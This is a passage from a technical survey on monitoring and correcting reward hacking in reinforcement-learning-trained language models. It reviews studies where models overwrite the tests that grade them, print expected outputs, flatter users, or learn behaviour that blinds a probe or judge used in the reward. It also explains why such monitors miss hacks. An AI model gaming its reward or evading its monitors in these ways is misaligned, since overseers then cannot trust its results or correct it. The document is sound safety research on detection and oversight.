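| 1 | 3% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 18% | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 53% | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 13 | 96% | 0.96 | 0.01 |

The monitor with the moving reference never comes close to raising an alarm. With a threshold of 0.05, the monitor with the fixed reference raises one at the eighth update.

KL divergence can be even worse over two steps. Cohen and colleagues point out that a candidate and a trusted policy can both be arbitrarily close to a third policy while the candidate's divergence from the trusted policy is infinite. This happens if the trusted policy never takes an action that the other two take very rarely. Cohen and colleagues were discussing imitation, with the imitator as the third policy, but the same fact applies to a chain of model versions, so passing each comparison doesn't guarantee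 that the last version is close to the first.

The values in the table are calculated, not measured experimentally. Khalifa et al. and Deng et al. both observed hacking increase over many training steps, but neither measured how much coverage changed from one step to the next.

Keeping the original reference prevents this kind of miss but causes more false alarms, because legitimate improvements add up just as hacks do. A developer could reasonably replace the reference only after people have checked the new version directly. Drift can then build up across replacements only through changes those people miss.

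## What happens when a policy is trained against its monitor?

Most of the monitors described so far score a finished policy for people to read, and the score doesn't affect the policy's reward. Developers can also put the score into the reward, so that training discourages whatever the monitor flags. This sometimes works well, but it makes the monitor part of the proxy, and training can then reward bad behaviour that the monitor misses along with good behaviour.

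### A detector that misses one hack in ten

If the monitor gives a response the score $m$ and the penalty has weight $\lambda$, the policy now optimises

$$\tilde R_{\text{new}}=\tilde R-\lambda m$$

Suppose a coding model can hack in ten ways, and a fixed detector always catches nine of them and never catches the tenth. If all ten are equally common before training, the detector catches 90 per cent of hacks at that point. The model receives a reward of 1 for passing the tests and loses 1 if it is flagged, and honest attempts pass 40 per cent of the time. An honest attempt then earns 0.4 on average, a hack the detector catches earns 0, and a hack it misses earns 1.

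In a simple model of training, each round multiplies every behaviour's share of responses by $e$ raised to its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. Each type of hack starts at 1 per cent of responses. The last two columns describe a different detector, which randomly misses one in ten hacks of every type.

| Rounds | Hacks, fixed blind spot | Hacks detected | Hacks, random misses | Hacks detected |
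|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 19% | 6% | 2.4% | 90% |
| 10 | 82% | 0.04% | 0.6% | 90% |

The two detectors are equally accurate at the start. With random misses, every hack earns an average reward of 0.1, less than an honest attempt, so the policy stops hacking. With the fixed blind spot, training removes the nine types of hack the detector catches and makes the tenth, which it misses, more common.

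A monitor that only reports would also miss the tenth type, but it wouldn't make that type more common. Reporting still creates some pressure, because people act on reports. If every training recipe produces a hacked policy and a developer keeps retraining until the monitor doesn't flag the result, a monitor that misses one hacked policy in ten will pass one after about ten attempts on average. This pressure is much weaker than a penalty during training, since it uses one verdict per policy instead of one per response.

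### Penalising a measured divergence

A penalty on the exact divergence from a reference policy doesn't have this blind spot. Theorem 5.1 from Laidlaw and colleagues holds for every policy inside the reference's support, including one that training selected for its high score. A policy can reduce the penalty only by behaving more like the reference. A detector's accuracy, by contrast, is an average over a particular set of examples and may not hold for the policies that training produces later.

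The guarantee is only as reliable as the divergence estimate. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations and a divergence of 1, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. If the estimate is 1 but the real divergence is 4, the correct bound is $(0.9-0.6\times2)/0.8=-0.375$, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

A classifier's estimate of the density ratio also goes out of date when the policy changes. In the first on-ramp example, a classifier trained on the candidate's behaviour would learn a ratio of 30 for stopped cars and 1.03 for short waits. If training then led the policy to make every car wait briefly, the old classifier would give a divergence of 0.03, while the true value would be 2.45. Methods such as ORPO therefore retrain the classifier alongside the policy.

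This retraining needs only new samples from the two policies, so coverage is easier to keep up to date than a hack detector, which also needs new labels. Somebody has to recognise a new kind of hack before they can label it. For a language model that answers a single prompt, developers can avoid the classifier by computing the ratio from both models' probabilities. The remaining error is sampling noise, which has no pattern for training to reinforce.

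A policy can stay within a limit that is measured exactly and still be bad. For example, Cohen and colleagues trained teaching agents under a fixed KL budget, and the agents learned to say nothing.

### Probes and judges in the reward

Recent experiments have included reward-hacking detectors in the training reward. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three tasks with flawed rewards. In the coding task, which extends one they published in 2025, the model's code could replace the tests that graded it. In a medical task, the model earned half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. In a biography-writing task, the reward gave double weight to the number of factual claims, whether or not they were true.

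Each experiment used ten random seeds. A coding run counted as hacked if exploits outnumbered correct solutions, or if correctness fell below half its original rate. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the standard coding problems were hacked.

The researchers then set the penalty for a flag equal to the reward for a correct solution. One monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, trained on examples of deception from other tasks. The other was a larger language model, Qwen3 235B, used as a judge of the finished response. On a test set before training, the probe was right 76 per cent of the time and the judge 86 per cent. Most runs still ended in reward hacking with either monitor.

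To separate inaccuracy from other weaknesses, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with 90, 70 and 50 per cent accuracy by randomly flipping the true labels. The 90 and 70 per cent versions suppressed hacking at least as well as the real monitors, with task performance at least as good. This agrees with the ten-hack example, where random misses did far less damage than a fixed blind spot.

Random errors still affect whether hacking earns more reward than honest attempts. A correct solution earned 3, code that compiled earned 0.5, and a flag subtracted 3. Honest attempts succeeded about 35 per cent of the time when hacking began to spread. Wong and colleagues give the values in the first row below, and the other two rows use the same arithmetic.

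| Monitor accuracy | Average reward for hacking | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 |

By this calculation, hacking still yields more reward than honest attempts under the 70 per cent monitor, so the real monitors failed to beat a fairly low standard. Raising the penalty from 3 to 5 would make honest attempts slightly better than hacking at 70 per cent accuracy. No penalty would do so at 50 per cent, because the flags then contain no information. A larger penalty also has no effect on hacks that a monitor never flags. The comparison also depends on how often honest attempts succeed. When Wong and colleagues used easier problems without a monitor, hacking emerged in 60 per cent of runs, down from all of them.

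Judges' accuracy before training didn't predict which would work best. Four judges were about equally accurate beforehand, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. Policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4 per cent of test problems, compared with 12.7 per cent for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Judges outside the reward also became less accurate. In three runs, the accuracy of the Qwen judge used in the reward fell by 43 per cent, and that of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 per cent on the same policies.

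Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better, but under the heaviest penalty, which was scaled to the monitor's score, 40 per cent of runs collapsed into useless answers. The researchers also tried screening, which drops flagged responses from training instead of penalising them. Even when screening used perfect labels, four of ten runs still ended up hacking. The labels covered only successful hacks, so failed attempts and correct solutions that also replaced the tests stayed in the training data, and the hacking behaviour spread.

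In one run, a very sensitive probe lost much of its ability to detect hacks during training, though the run looked like a complete success because the model never hacked. The probe flagged about 60 per cent of responses at the start, all of them wrongly, and almost none by the end. Wong and colleagues tested it on known hacks from other runs and found that its detection rate had fallen from 89 per cent before this training to 48 per cent after it.

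In the other two tasks, they combined several changes, including more sensitive thresholds, easier problems and a stronger judge. In the medical task, the hacking rate fell by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the flaw, and performance fell by at most 1.2 points. In the biography task, the best judge lowered the hacking rate by 86 points, but the best probe lowered it by only 9. With that judge, evidence supported 32 per cent of the claims, compared with 11 per cent without a monitor and 49 per cent when the reward had no flaw, so suppressing the hack recovered only part of what the model could have learned.

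### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

Jiang, Li and colleagues (*HACKTRACE*, 2026) had more success with a detector that reads activations. They trained the detector on about 20,000 labelled shortcuts, including thousands of failed attempts, by Qwen3-8B, the model they later trained with reinforcement learning. In that later training, they gave a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests and subtracted the detector's score, between 0 and 1, multiplied by a penalty weight.

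The experiment compared HackTrace with a self-report probe, which reads the model's activations after it is asked whether it responded truthfully. GPT-5.4 judged which passing solutions involved cheating. The table gives results on held-out problems over 120 training steps. The training set for these runs included some problems whose visible tests were wrong, so no honest solution could pass them.

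| Penalty weight | Cheating share of passes, HackTrace | Honest passes per attempt, HackTrace | Cheating share of passes, self-report | Honest passes per attempt, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 8.2% | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% | 52.5% | 17.3% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% | 38.8% | 20.7% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% | 4.4% | 28.5% |

The weakest penalty failed even though HackTrace detected the cheating. HackTrace gave cheating passes an average score of 0.88, but at a weight of 0.5 they still earned a reward of 0.56, compared with about −0.08 for a failed attempt. Jiang and colleagues could not explain why the self-report probe did better at this weight.

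When the penalty is strong, false alarms can take away more reward than an honest solution earns by passing. In runs with a penalty weight of 10 and only correct visible tests, the self-report probe deducted an average of 1.99 from honest passing solutions late in training, about twice what they had earned by passing, while HackTrace deducted 0.05. Jiang and colleagues continued ten pairs of these runs to 360 steps. With the self-report probe, empty solutions rose from 41 to 90 per cent of attempts, and honest passes fell to 2 per cent, compared with 22 per cent with HackTrace. Policies trained with a self-report probe refitted on more complete labels did not show this decline.

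Jiang and colleagues also tried a word-based detector as the penalty. Its AUROC on the policy's own passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240, so it usually ranked cheating solutions as more honest than honest ones. Cheating returned to 46 per cent of passing solutions in training. An activation detector outside the reward flagged 96 per cent of those cheats.

The policy was trained against only the word-based detector, so this comparison doesn't show that activations are safer than text. In separate runs with a later version of HackTrace in the reward, that version still had an AUROC of 0.94 late in training, although only 36 cheating solutions were left to measure it on. A penalty based on 22 features of the finished code also remained effective for 240 steps.

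Training data may explain most of the difference from the probe that failed for Wong and colleagues. That probe had learned from deception in unrelated tasks, and when they trained another on hacks from their own coding runs, it suppressed hacking too. The prompt may also matter, because Jiang and colleagues told the model that it could recognise the example inputs and print the expected answers. Their results may not apply to hacks that a model discovers without such permission.

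### Training the detector against an exploiter

Developers can also train a policy to evade a detector before they rely on that detector. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two models against each other while keeping the reward model fixed. The Hacker, a language model, was rewarded for scoring highly and for avoiding detection. The Auditor, a classifier, took the reward model's activations as input and was retrained on the Hacker's responses, including earlier ones that it had missed.

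The Auditor needs examples labelled as exploits, so Beigi and colleagues selected Hacker responses that met two conditions. The response had to score higher than the answer people preferred, and its activations had to differ from the rejected answer's in a different direction than the preferred answer's did. This avoids hand-labelling each new exploit, but it relies on the reward model's activations to represent what people prefer.

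In the second stage, they froze the Auditor and trained a new policy. Its reward shrank towards zero when the Auditor gave a response a high probability of being an exploit. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, all in percentages except helpfulness, which is a score. Sycophancy is how often the model gave in to a user who disagreed with a correct answer, and code gaming is how often it exploited the tests.

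| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Held-out coding tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| With the frozen Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

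The pattern was the same for Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and in a third task where the hack was writing overlong summaries. Of these methods, the KL penalty is the closest to a coverage penalty. It reduced both kinds of hacking, but less than the Auditor did, and it left the model less helpful and worse at coding than standard training did. A chi-squared penalty or a different strength of KL penalty might have done better.

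Beigi and colleagues argue that freezing the Auditor is safe because it has already faced an opponent trained to avoid it. This seems only partly right, since code gaming still rose from 3.8 to 18.4 per cent. The Auditor also generalised unevenly to hacks outside its training. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy lowered code gaming from 61.3 to 48.2 per cent, compared with 19.6 per cent for one trained on code gaming.

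### Which lessons carry over to coverage?

None of these three studies trained a policy against a coverage monitor. Their detectors checked responses, code or activations for signs of hacking, and didn't measure how often the reference policy behaves the same way. The experiments with ORPO and KL penalties come closer, but they measured how well the trained policies performed, not whether a coverage alarm would still have caught the hacked ones.

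The danger of training against a fixed detector probably also applies to coverage measures that use a trained network or a partial summary of behaviour, such as a frozen density-ratio classifier or the share of outliers among a reward model's internal vectors. Training might reduce the share of outliers without bringing the policy's behaviour back towards the reference.

False alarms could be an even bigger problem for coverage. A hack detector is supposed to ignore honest improvements, but a divergence penalty also applies to them. The improved Wordle policy had an ESS of 0.03, which corresponds to a chi-squared divergence of about 32 over whole games. If the proxy's correlation with the true reward were 0.8, the penalty from Theorem 5.1 would be about 3.4 standard deviations of proxy reward. Training with that penalty would probably have prevented the policy from improving as much.

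Poor performance on unfamiliar hacks is less likely to carry over to coverage measures, which use no examples of hacking. They can detect a new kind of hack as easily as an old one if the reference model rarely does anything similar. They are weaker on hacks that the reference model already produces. With Jiang and colleagues' prompt, Qwen3-8B passed by cheating in about 16 per cent of attempts before reinforcement learning. If training had changed only how often it passed by cheating, ESS could not have fallen below about 0.16, even if every attempt became a cheat.

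These strengths and weaknesses suggest putting a hack detector in the reward and keeping a coverage monitor outside it. The detector that caught 96 per cent of cheats while kept out of the reward supports this. The three judges that lost accuracy were also kept out of the reward, so that alone isn't enough, but they read the same responses with the same instructions as the judge in the reward. A coverage monitor uses different information, so it should share fewer of that judge's mistakes, although none of these studies tested this. It is less independent if the reward already includes a KL penalty, as it usually does in RLHF, because training then directly reduces a quantity the monitor might measure.

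## What settles whether a flagged policy is hacking?

A coverage alarm shows that a policy's behaviour has changed. Deciding whether the change is a hack requires information about which results are good, and more logging from the same training run cannot provide it. Moya and colleagues prove this for training in which an automatic verifier accepts or rejects each response, and a hack is a wrong response that the verifier accepts.

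### Two tasks with the same training record

In their language-model experiment, a model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, giving a twelve-digit answer, but the verifier checks only the last two digits. Suppose a monitor has the complete training record, with every prompt, response and verdict, and the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients at every step. The task could have two versions. In one, the designer cares only about the last two digits, so every accepted answer is correct. In the other, the designer wants all twelve digits right, so some accepted answers are hacks.

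Start both versions with the same model, prompts, verifier and random choices. The model gives the same first response in both, the verifier gives the same verdict, and training makes the same update. If the two records match up to any given step, the next step must match too, so by induction the whole records are identical. A monitor that uses nothing else has to make the same decision in both versions. Averaged over the random choices, this gives

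$$P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{some accepted answers are hacks})=P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{no accepted answers are hacks})$$

The detection rate therefore equals the false-alarm rate. If the monitor flags 90 per cent of the hacked runs in the second version, it also flags 90 per cent of the clean runs in the first.

Knowing that some accepted answers are hacks does not help to find them. Moya and colleagues show this by swapping the labels on accepted answers, so that correct answers become hacks and hacks become correct. The swap doesn't change the record, so any prediction about a particular accepted answer is wrong under one of the two labellings. For the same reason, no update based on the record alone is guaranteed to fix hacking, since an update that makes hacks less likely under one labelling makes correct answers less likely under the other.

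The proof assumes that the verifier stays fixed, that it never rejects a correct answer, and that the monitor has no outside information about which answers are correct. Dropping the second assumption doesn't help the monitor, because the two indistinguishable labellings are still possible. The third assumption matters most, because a monitor that has the replacement rules and can apply them would find the wrong answers immediately. Moya and colleagues therefore limit their claim to guarantees that hold under every possible labelling, and a monitor may still succeed on a particular task.

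### What a checked reference adds

Coverage measures such as ESS, the floor fraction and KL divergence depend only on how the two policies behave, so they also come out the same in both versions of the task. The extra information comes from the people who checked the reference policy. If they found that 1 per cent of its responses are hacks, a labelling under which half of them are hacks is no longer possible. A candidate close to the reference then can't hack much more often than the reference does. For hack rates $p_H$ and $p_{H,\text{ref}}$, Moya and colleagues apply a standard result called Pinsker's inequality:

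$$|p_H-p_{H,\text{ref}}|\le\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$$

At a KL divergence of 0.02, the two rates differ by at most 10 percentage points, so the candidate's rate could be anywhere from 0 to 11 per cent. The chi-squared bound from earlier is tighter for rare hacks, and at a divergence of 0.04 it limits the candidate's rate to about 3 per cent. Neither bound shows whether the rate has gone up or down.

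Pulling a policy back towards its reference can even increase hacking. Moya and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two accepted answers, one correct and one wrong. If training has made the policy favour the correct answer more than the reference does, a penalty that restores the reference's proportions makes the policy give the wrong answer more often.

A flagged policy often acts where the reference left few examples, so checking the reference reveals little about the policy. Its new behaviour might be entirely correct or entirely hacked. Both cases occurred in the Wordle study, where the ESS alarm flagged a policy that improved without hacking as well as those that hacked.

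### Most alarms are false when hacks are rare

Suppose a developer screens 1,000 candidate policies, and 2 per cent of them are hacked. The monitor detects 95 per cent of hacked policies and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. It flags 19 of the 20 hacked policies and 98 of the other 980. Only 19 of the 117 alarms are real, or about 16 per cent. In general, if a share $\pi$ of candidates are hacked, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, then

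$$P(\text{hacked}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

The alarm is still useful, because the probability that a policy is hacking is 2 per cent before monitoring, 16 per cent if the alarm goes off, and about 0.1 per cent if it doesn't.

Benchmarks can make a monitor look much more reliable than this, because they contain so many bad policies. In Polynomaly, the benchmark by Pan and colleagues, about half the policies were problematic. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, 91 per cent of the alarms there would be real.

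The 98 false alarms are also unlikely to fall evenly across the honest candidates. They probably include many of the most improved ones, which a developer would lose by throwing out every flagged policy.

A second test can separate the hacked policies from the honest ones with a reasonable amount of work, since it has to examine 117 policies instead of 1,000. If it detects 90 per cent of hacks, wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest policies, and makes errors unrelated to the monitor's, it would flag about 17 hacked policies and 5 honest ones. More than three-quarters of the policies still flagged would then be hacked. A second coverage measure would do much worse, because it would tend to flag the same improved policies as the monitor.

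Some companies already use logs to screen policies before testing them on users. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes two published cases. At Criteo, an advertising company, researchers used logged data to remove poor recommendation policies, because live tests often took several weeks and a bad policy could lose money. A 2025 study at Adyen did something similar with payment-processing policies. According to the Wordle study, both used logs to filter policies before live testing, not to replace live testing.

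These companies estimate how much reward a new policy would earn, which is a different task from detecting hacks. If the logged reward is a flawed proxy, such as clicks, a policy that exploits it could pass the filter with a high score.

### Running the candidate

The most direct second test is to run the candidate and measure its true reward, but the verdict can depend on the measure. Roussel at first counted only whether a policy solved each Wordle game, and by that measure the solving hacker would have passed as an improvement. Its loss in true reward was visible only under the graded measure he adopted later.

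Direct evaluation needs many runs to detect a small drop in success rate. If a policy's success rate falls from 95 to 93 per cent, a developer needs about 2,200 runs of each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Giving both policies the same tasks can reduce this number, because neither can then get easier tasks. Roussel gave every policy the same 200 secret words.

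More runs do not help if the evaluation uses the same flawed verifier as training, because they only add more records of the same kind.

Even a separate evaluator can share the weakness that a policy learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with another language model as judge. They deliberately added a bonus for a known bias, such as favoring answers that praise themselves, and kept a separate score without the bonus. This let them observe hacking that is normally hard to see because there is no direct measure of an open-ended answer's quality.

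The table compares a model trained with the self-praise bonus with one trained without any bonus, both on instruction-following tasks.

| Benchmark | No bonus | Self-praise bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 33.3 | 23.7 |
| Arena-Hard, scored by a language model that compares answers | 8.5 | 10.5 |

The hacked model was clearly worse at following instructions but scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's evaluator may reward some patterns that the hacks produce. A developer who used only Arena-Hard as the second test would have cleared this policy.

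### Auditing a sample of answers

An audit checks whether individual accepted answers are correct. A small random sample is enough for a rough verdict. If 20 of 100 audited answers are wrong, the hacked share of all accepted answers is probably between 13 and 29 per cent.

A coverage monitor can help choose which answers to audit, provided that ordinary-looking answers also have some chance of selection. Suppose a candidate policy has 1,000 accepted answers, 100 of them unusual for the reference policy. An auditor checks all 100 and finds 60 hacks, then checks a random tenth of the other 900 and finds 3. Each of those 3 represents 10 hacks, so the estimated total is 90 hacks, or 9 per cent of the accepted answers. Checking only the unusual answers would have missed about a third of the hacks.

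Moya and colleagues use the same weighting to correct a policy during training. Their method, projected audit correction, estimates two directions in the space of the model's parameters. One, $g$, raises the probability of acceptance most steeply, and the other, $h$, does the same for the probability of a hack. Moving against $h$ reduces hacks, but it may also reduce correct answers, because both depend on the same parameters. The method therefore removes the part of $h$ that lies along $g$:

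$$h_\perp=h-\frac{g\cdot h}{\|g\|^2}\,g$$

To first order, a small step against $h_\perp$ leaves the acceptance rate unchanged. Every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, so any decrease in the rate of accepted hacks is matched by an equal increase in the rate of accepted correct answers.

For example, if $g=(2,0)$ and $h=(1,1)$, moving by $-0.01h$ lowers both the hack rate and the acceptance rate by 2 percentage points, so the rate of correct answers doesn't change. In this case $h_\perp$ is $(0,1)$, and moving by $-0.01h_\perp$ lowers the hack rate by 1 point and raises the rate of correct answers by 1 point.

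The verifier's reward still pushes the policy towards hacks wherever they are an easy way to get accepted, so the correction has to be stronger than that push. Moya and colleagues prove that when it is, hacks decrease and correct answers increase at that moment in training. Their proof assumes exact gradients and audits that cover every hack the policy produces.

They tested the method on the digit task with Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. Each prompt included a hint that had the right last two digits and at least one error earlier on, so copying it produced a hack. The model first learned from a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. It then went through 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, with 16 responses per round. The table shows results on test prompts, averaged over five runs.

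| Training | Share of accepted answers audited | Correct | Hacks | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | None | 30.5% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Verifier reward alone | None | 2.2% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| Projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% | 98.9% |
| Projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% | 99.5% |
| Correction without projection | All | 98.4% | 1.2% | 99.7% |
| Correction without projection | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% | 99.5% |

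The acceptance rate is almost the same in the last five rows, although the policy trained on verifier reward alone is nearly always wrong and the others are nearly always right. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers kept most of the benefit and took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them.

The projection mattered less than the audits. Without the projection, the correction ended with slightly more correct answers but improved more slowly. After five rounds with full auditing, 65.6 per cent of answers were correct without the projection and 85.0 per cent with it.

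This was an easy case for auditing because the task had one planted hack and a program could check every answer perfectly. In the language-model runs, every accepted answer also had some chance of being audited. In a smaller experiment with a simpler neural policy, Moya and colleagues audited only a fixed set of possible answers, and hacks remained common when that set was small. Real audits would also contain mistakes, which Moya and colleagues acknowledge can weaken the correction.

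### Changing what should not matter

An evaluator stress test requires only changes that should not affect the quality of a response, so it can be run without correct answers. If a robot's reward disappears after a slight change to the simulated physics, the robot was probably exploiting a fault in the simulator. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) applies the same reasoning to language models scored by a judge.

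They rewrite each response in two ways. Format changes turn paragraphs into bullet points or remove headings while keeping the meaning, and content changes paraphrase the text or extract its main points while keeping the format. If $\Delta_{\text{format}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{content}}$ are the average drops in the judge's score after each kind of change, the test computes

$$G=\frac{\Delta_{\text{format}}}{\Delta_{\text{format}}+\Delta_{\text{content}}+\epsilon}$$

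where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The test flags a response when $G$ is above about 0.6. In one of their examples, a clear and accurate summary lost 0.08 when its format changed and 0.15 when its content changed, so $G$ is about 0.35 and the summary passes. In another, a repetitive answer full of bullet points lost 0.31 with its format and gained 0.12 when reworded. Its $G$ is about 1.6, which is well above the threshold, although the paper describes $G$ as lying between 0 and 1.

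Akter and colleagues combined this test with two other detectors. One tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and people's ratings, and the other looks for invalid reasoning. On 1,200 responses labelled by people, they report that 74.2 per cent of alarms were correct and that the detectors found 78.6 per cent of gamed responses. These overall figures are probably too high, because they are identical to those for the best of the eight combinations of task and judge. Another table in the paper gives 71.7 and 75.2 per cent for the full set of detectors.

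Between 16 and 21 per cent of the responses in this test were gamed. If 2 per cent had been gamed, only about one alarm in five would have been real at the reported false-alarm rate of 6.2 per cent.

The stress test is weak on hacks that don't depend on format. On its own, it detected 14 per cent of confidently invented claims, 12 per cent of answers that flattered the user by agreeing, and 18 per cent of answers with fabricated citations. The correlation tracker found 67 to 71 per cent of these cases, but it needs human ratings, which already contain information about the true reward. The policy that stops cars on the ramp would probably also pass a stress test. Slightly different physics would still leave the highway fast and the ramp blocked, because the fault is in the choice of reward, not the simulator.

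The results for reinforcement learning in games and simulators are harder to interpret. Akter and colleagues report that 78.4 per cent of alarms were correct and that the method found 81.7 per cent of hacked episodes. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same two figures for a set of six detectors, tested on the same number of labelled episodes. At least two of the six compare the proxy reward with the true reward, which a monitor usually doesn't have. Another is close to a coverage monitor because it flags episodes whose actions are improbable given the previous two. The figures therefore can't count as evidence for stress tests alone.

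### Reading the transcripts

A language model can review what a flagged policy did, as the judges in an earlier section did. The limit that Moya and colleagues proved doesn't apply if the reviewer has general knowledge of what the task requires. A program that returns the expected output without computing anything looks wrong to a competent reader, even though the verifier accepted it.

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested how much a reviewer depends on the model's written reasoning. They collected 331 command-line tasks from public benchmarks, all with automatic tests that a model could pass without doing the job. Three leading models produced 3,632 hacks on these tasks. The most common hack was a solution that passed the tests but contained no real logic. Others replaced system programs or read the answer key.

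GPT-5.4 then gave a suspicion score to three versions of each hack: the original transcript, one with the reasoning rewritten to remove any open mention of hacking, and one with only the actions and their outputs. Bercovich and colleagues compared these scores with those for 2,352 honest solutions.

| Version of the hacked transcript | AUROC | Hacks detected at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
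| Original | 0.97 | 82% |
| Reasoning rewritten | 0.95 | 62% |
| Actions and outputs only | 0.92 | 44% |

When the monitor sees actions alone, the AUROC falls slightly, but detection at a realistic threshold falls by almost half. If 2 per cent of transcripts contained a hack, about 25 per cent of alarms would be real with the original reasoning and about 15 per cent with actions alone. The actions-only result matters because hacks aren't always visible in the reasoning, as EleutherAI found with early exploits.

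Two features of the test make the results hard to apply to trained policies. Bercovich and colleagues obtained the hacks by telling the models to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended, so hacking may have been more explicit in the reasoning than usual. The average score for honest solutions is identical in all three comparisons, so the reviewer apparently scored them only once, with their reasoning intact. A reviewer given only the actions for both hacks and honest solutions might do better or worse than the results in the table.

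A reviewer can also look at a whole training run. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent with search and calculation tools that reads the prompts, outputs and scores from each step and tries to find when hacking began. In their runs, it began between step 68 and step 478. An audit of the starting model or an early checkpoint could therefore be accurate for that model but no longer apply to the finished policy.

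### Repairing the reward with comparisons

People can often judge which of two runs is better even when they can't write down a correct reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses such judgements to fix the proxy reward. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current proxy, collects comparisons between that policy's runs and the reference policy's, and learns a correction to add to the proxy. The comparisons also help settle whether a flagged policy is hacking, since they show directly whether people prefer it to the reference policy they had checked.

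A person would presumably prefer a run of human driving to one in which cars never leave the ramp, but the proxy ranks the second run higher. The method could correct the proxy by raising the reward for the human run or lowering it for the other. It favours lowering, on the theory that most hacks arise because the proxy rewards some behaviour too highly. When the researchers removed this preference, the repaired proxy also began to reward the reference policy's mistakes, and training became less stable.

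The paper proves that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy. A policy that is optimal for the repaired reward makes no mistakes by that reward's standard, so none of its runs can rank below a run of the reference policy. The repaired reward agrees with every comparison people have made so far, and those comparisons already include this policy, so people can't have ranked any of its runs below the reference policy's either.

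This requires error-free judgements, comparisons of every possible pair of runs, and training that finds the exact optimum. People would also have to judge each run by how far its choices fell short of the best available ones, and the researchers doubt whether people would judge complete runs this way.

The method produced policies that outperformed the reference policy on the pandemic, glucose, traffic and tomato-watering tasks, and it matched or beat every alternative tested, though with only three random seeds. In the glucose simulator, however, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

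The researchers generated all the comparisons from the true reward, with some random error, instead of asking people. A run in the glucose simulator has 5,760 steps, and a person comparing two runs could easily miss a brief but dangerous mistake. Counting which policy wins more comparisons can also hide such a mistake, because a candidate could win 99 comparisons out of 100 and still have a lower average true reward if it did far worse in the one it lost.
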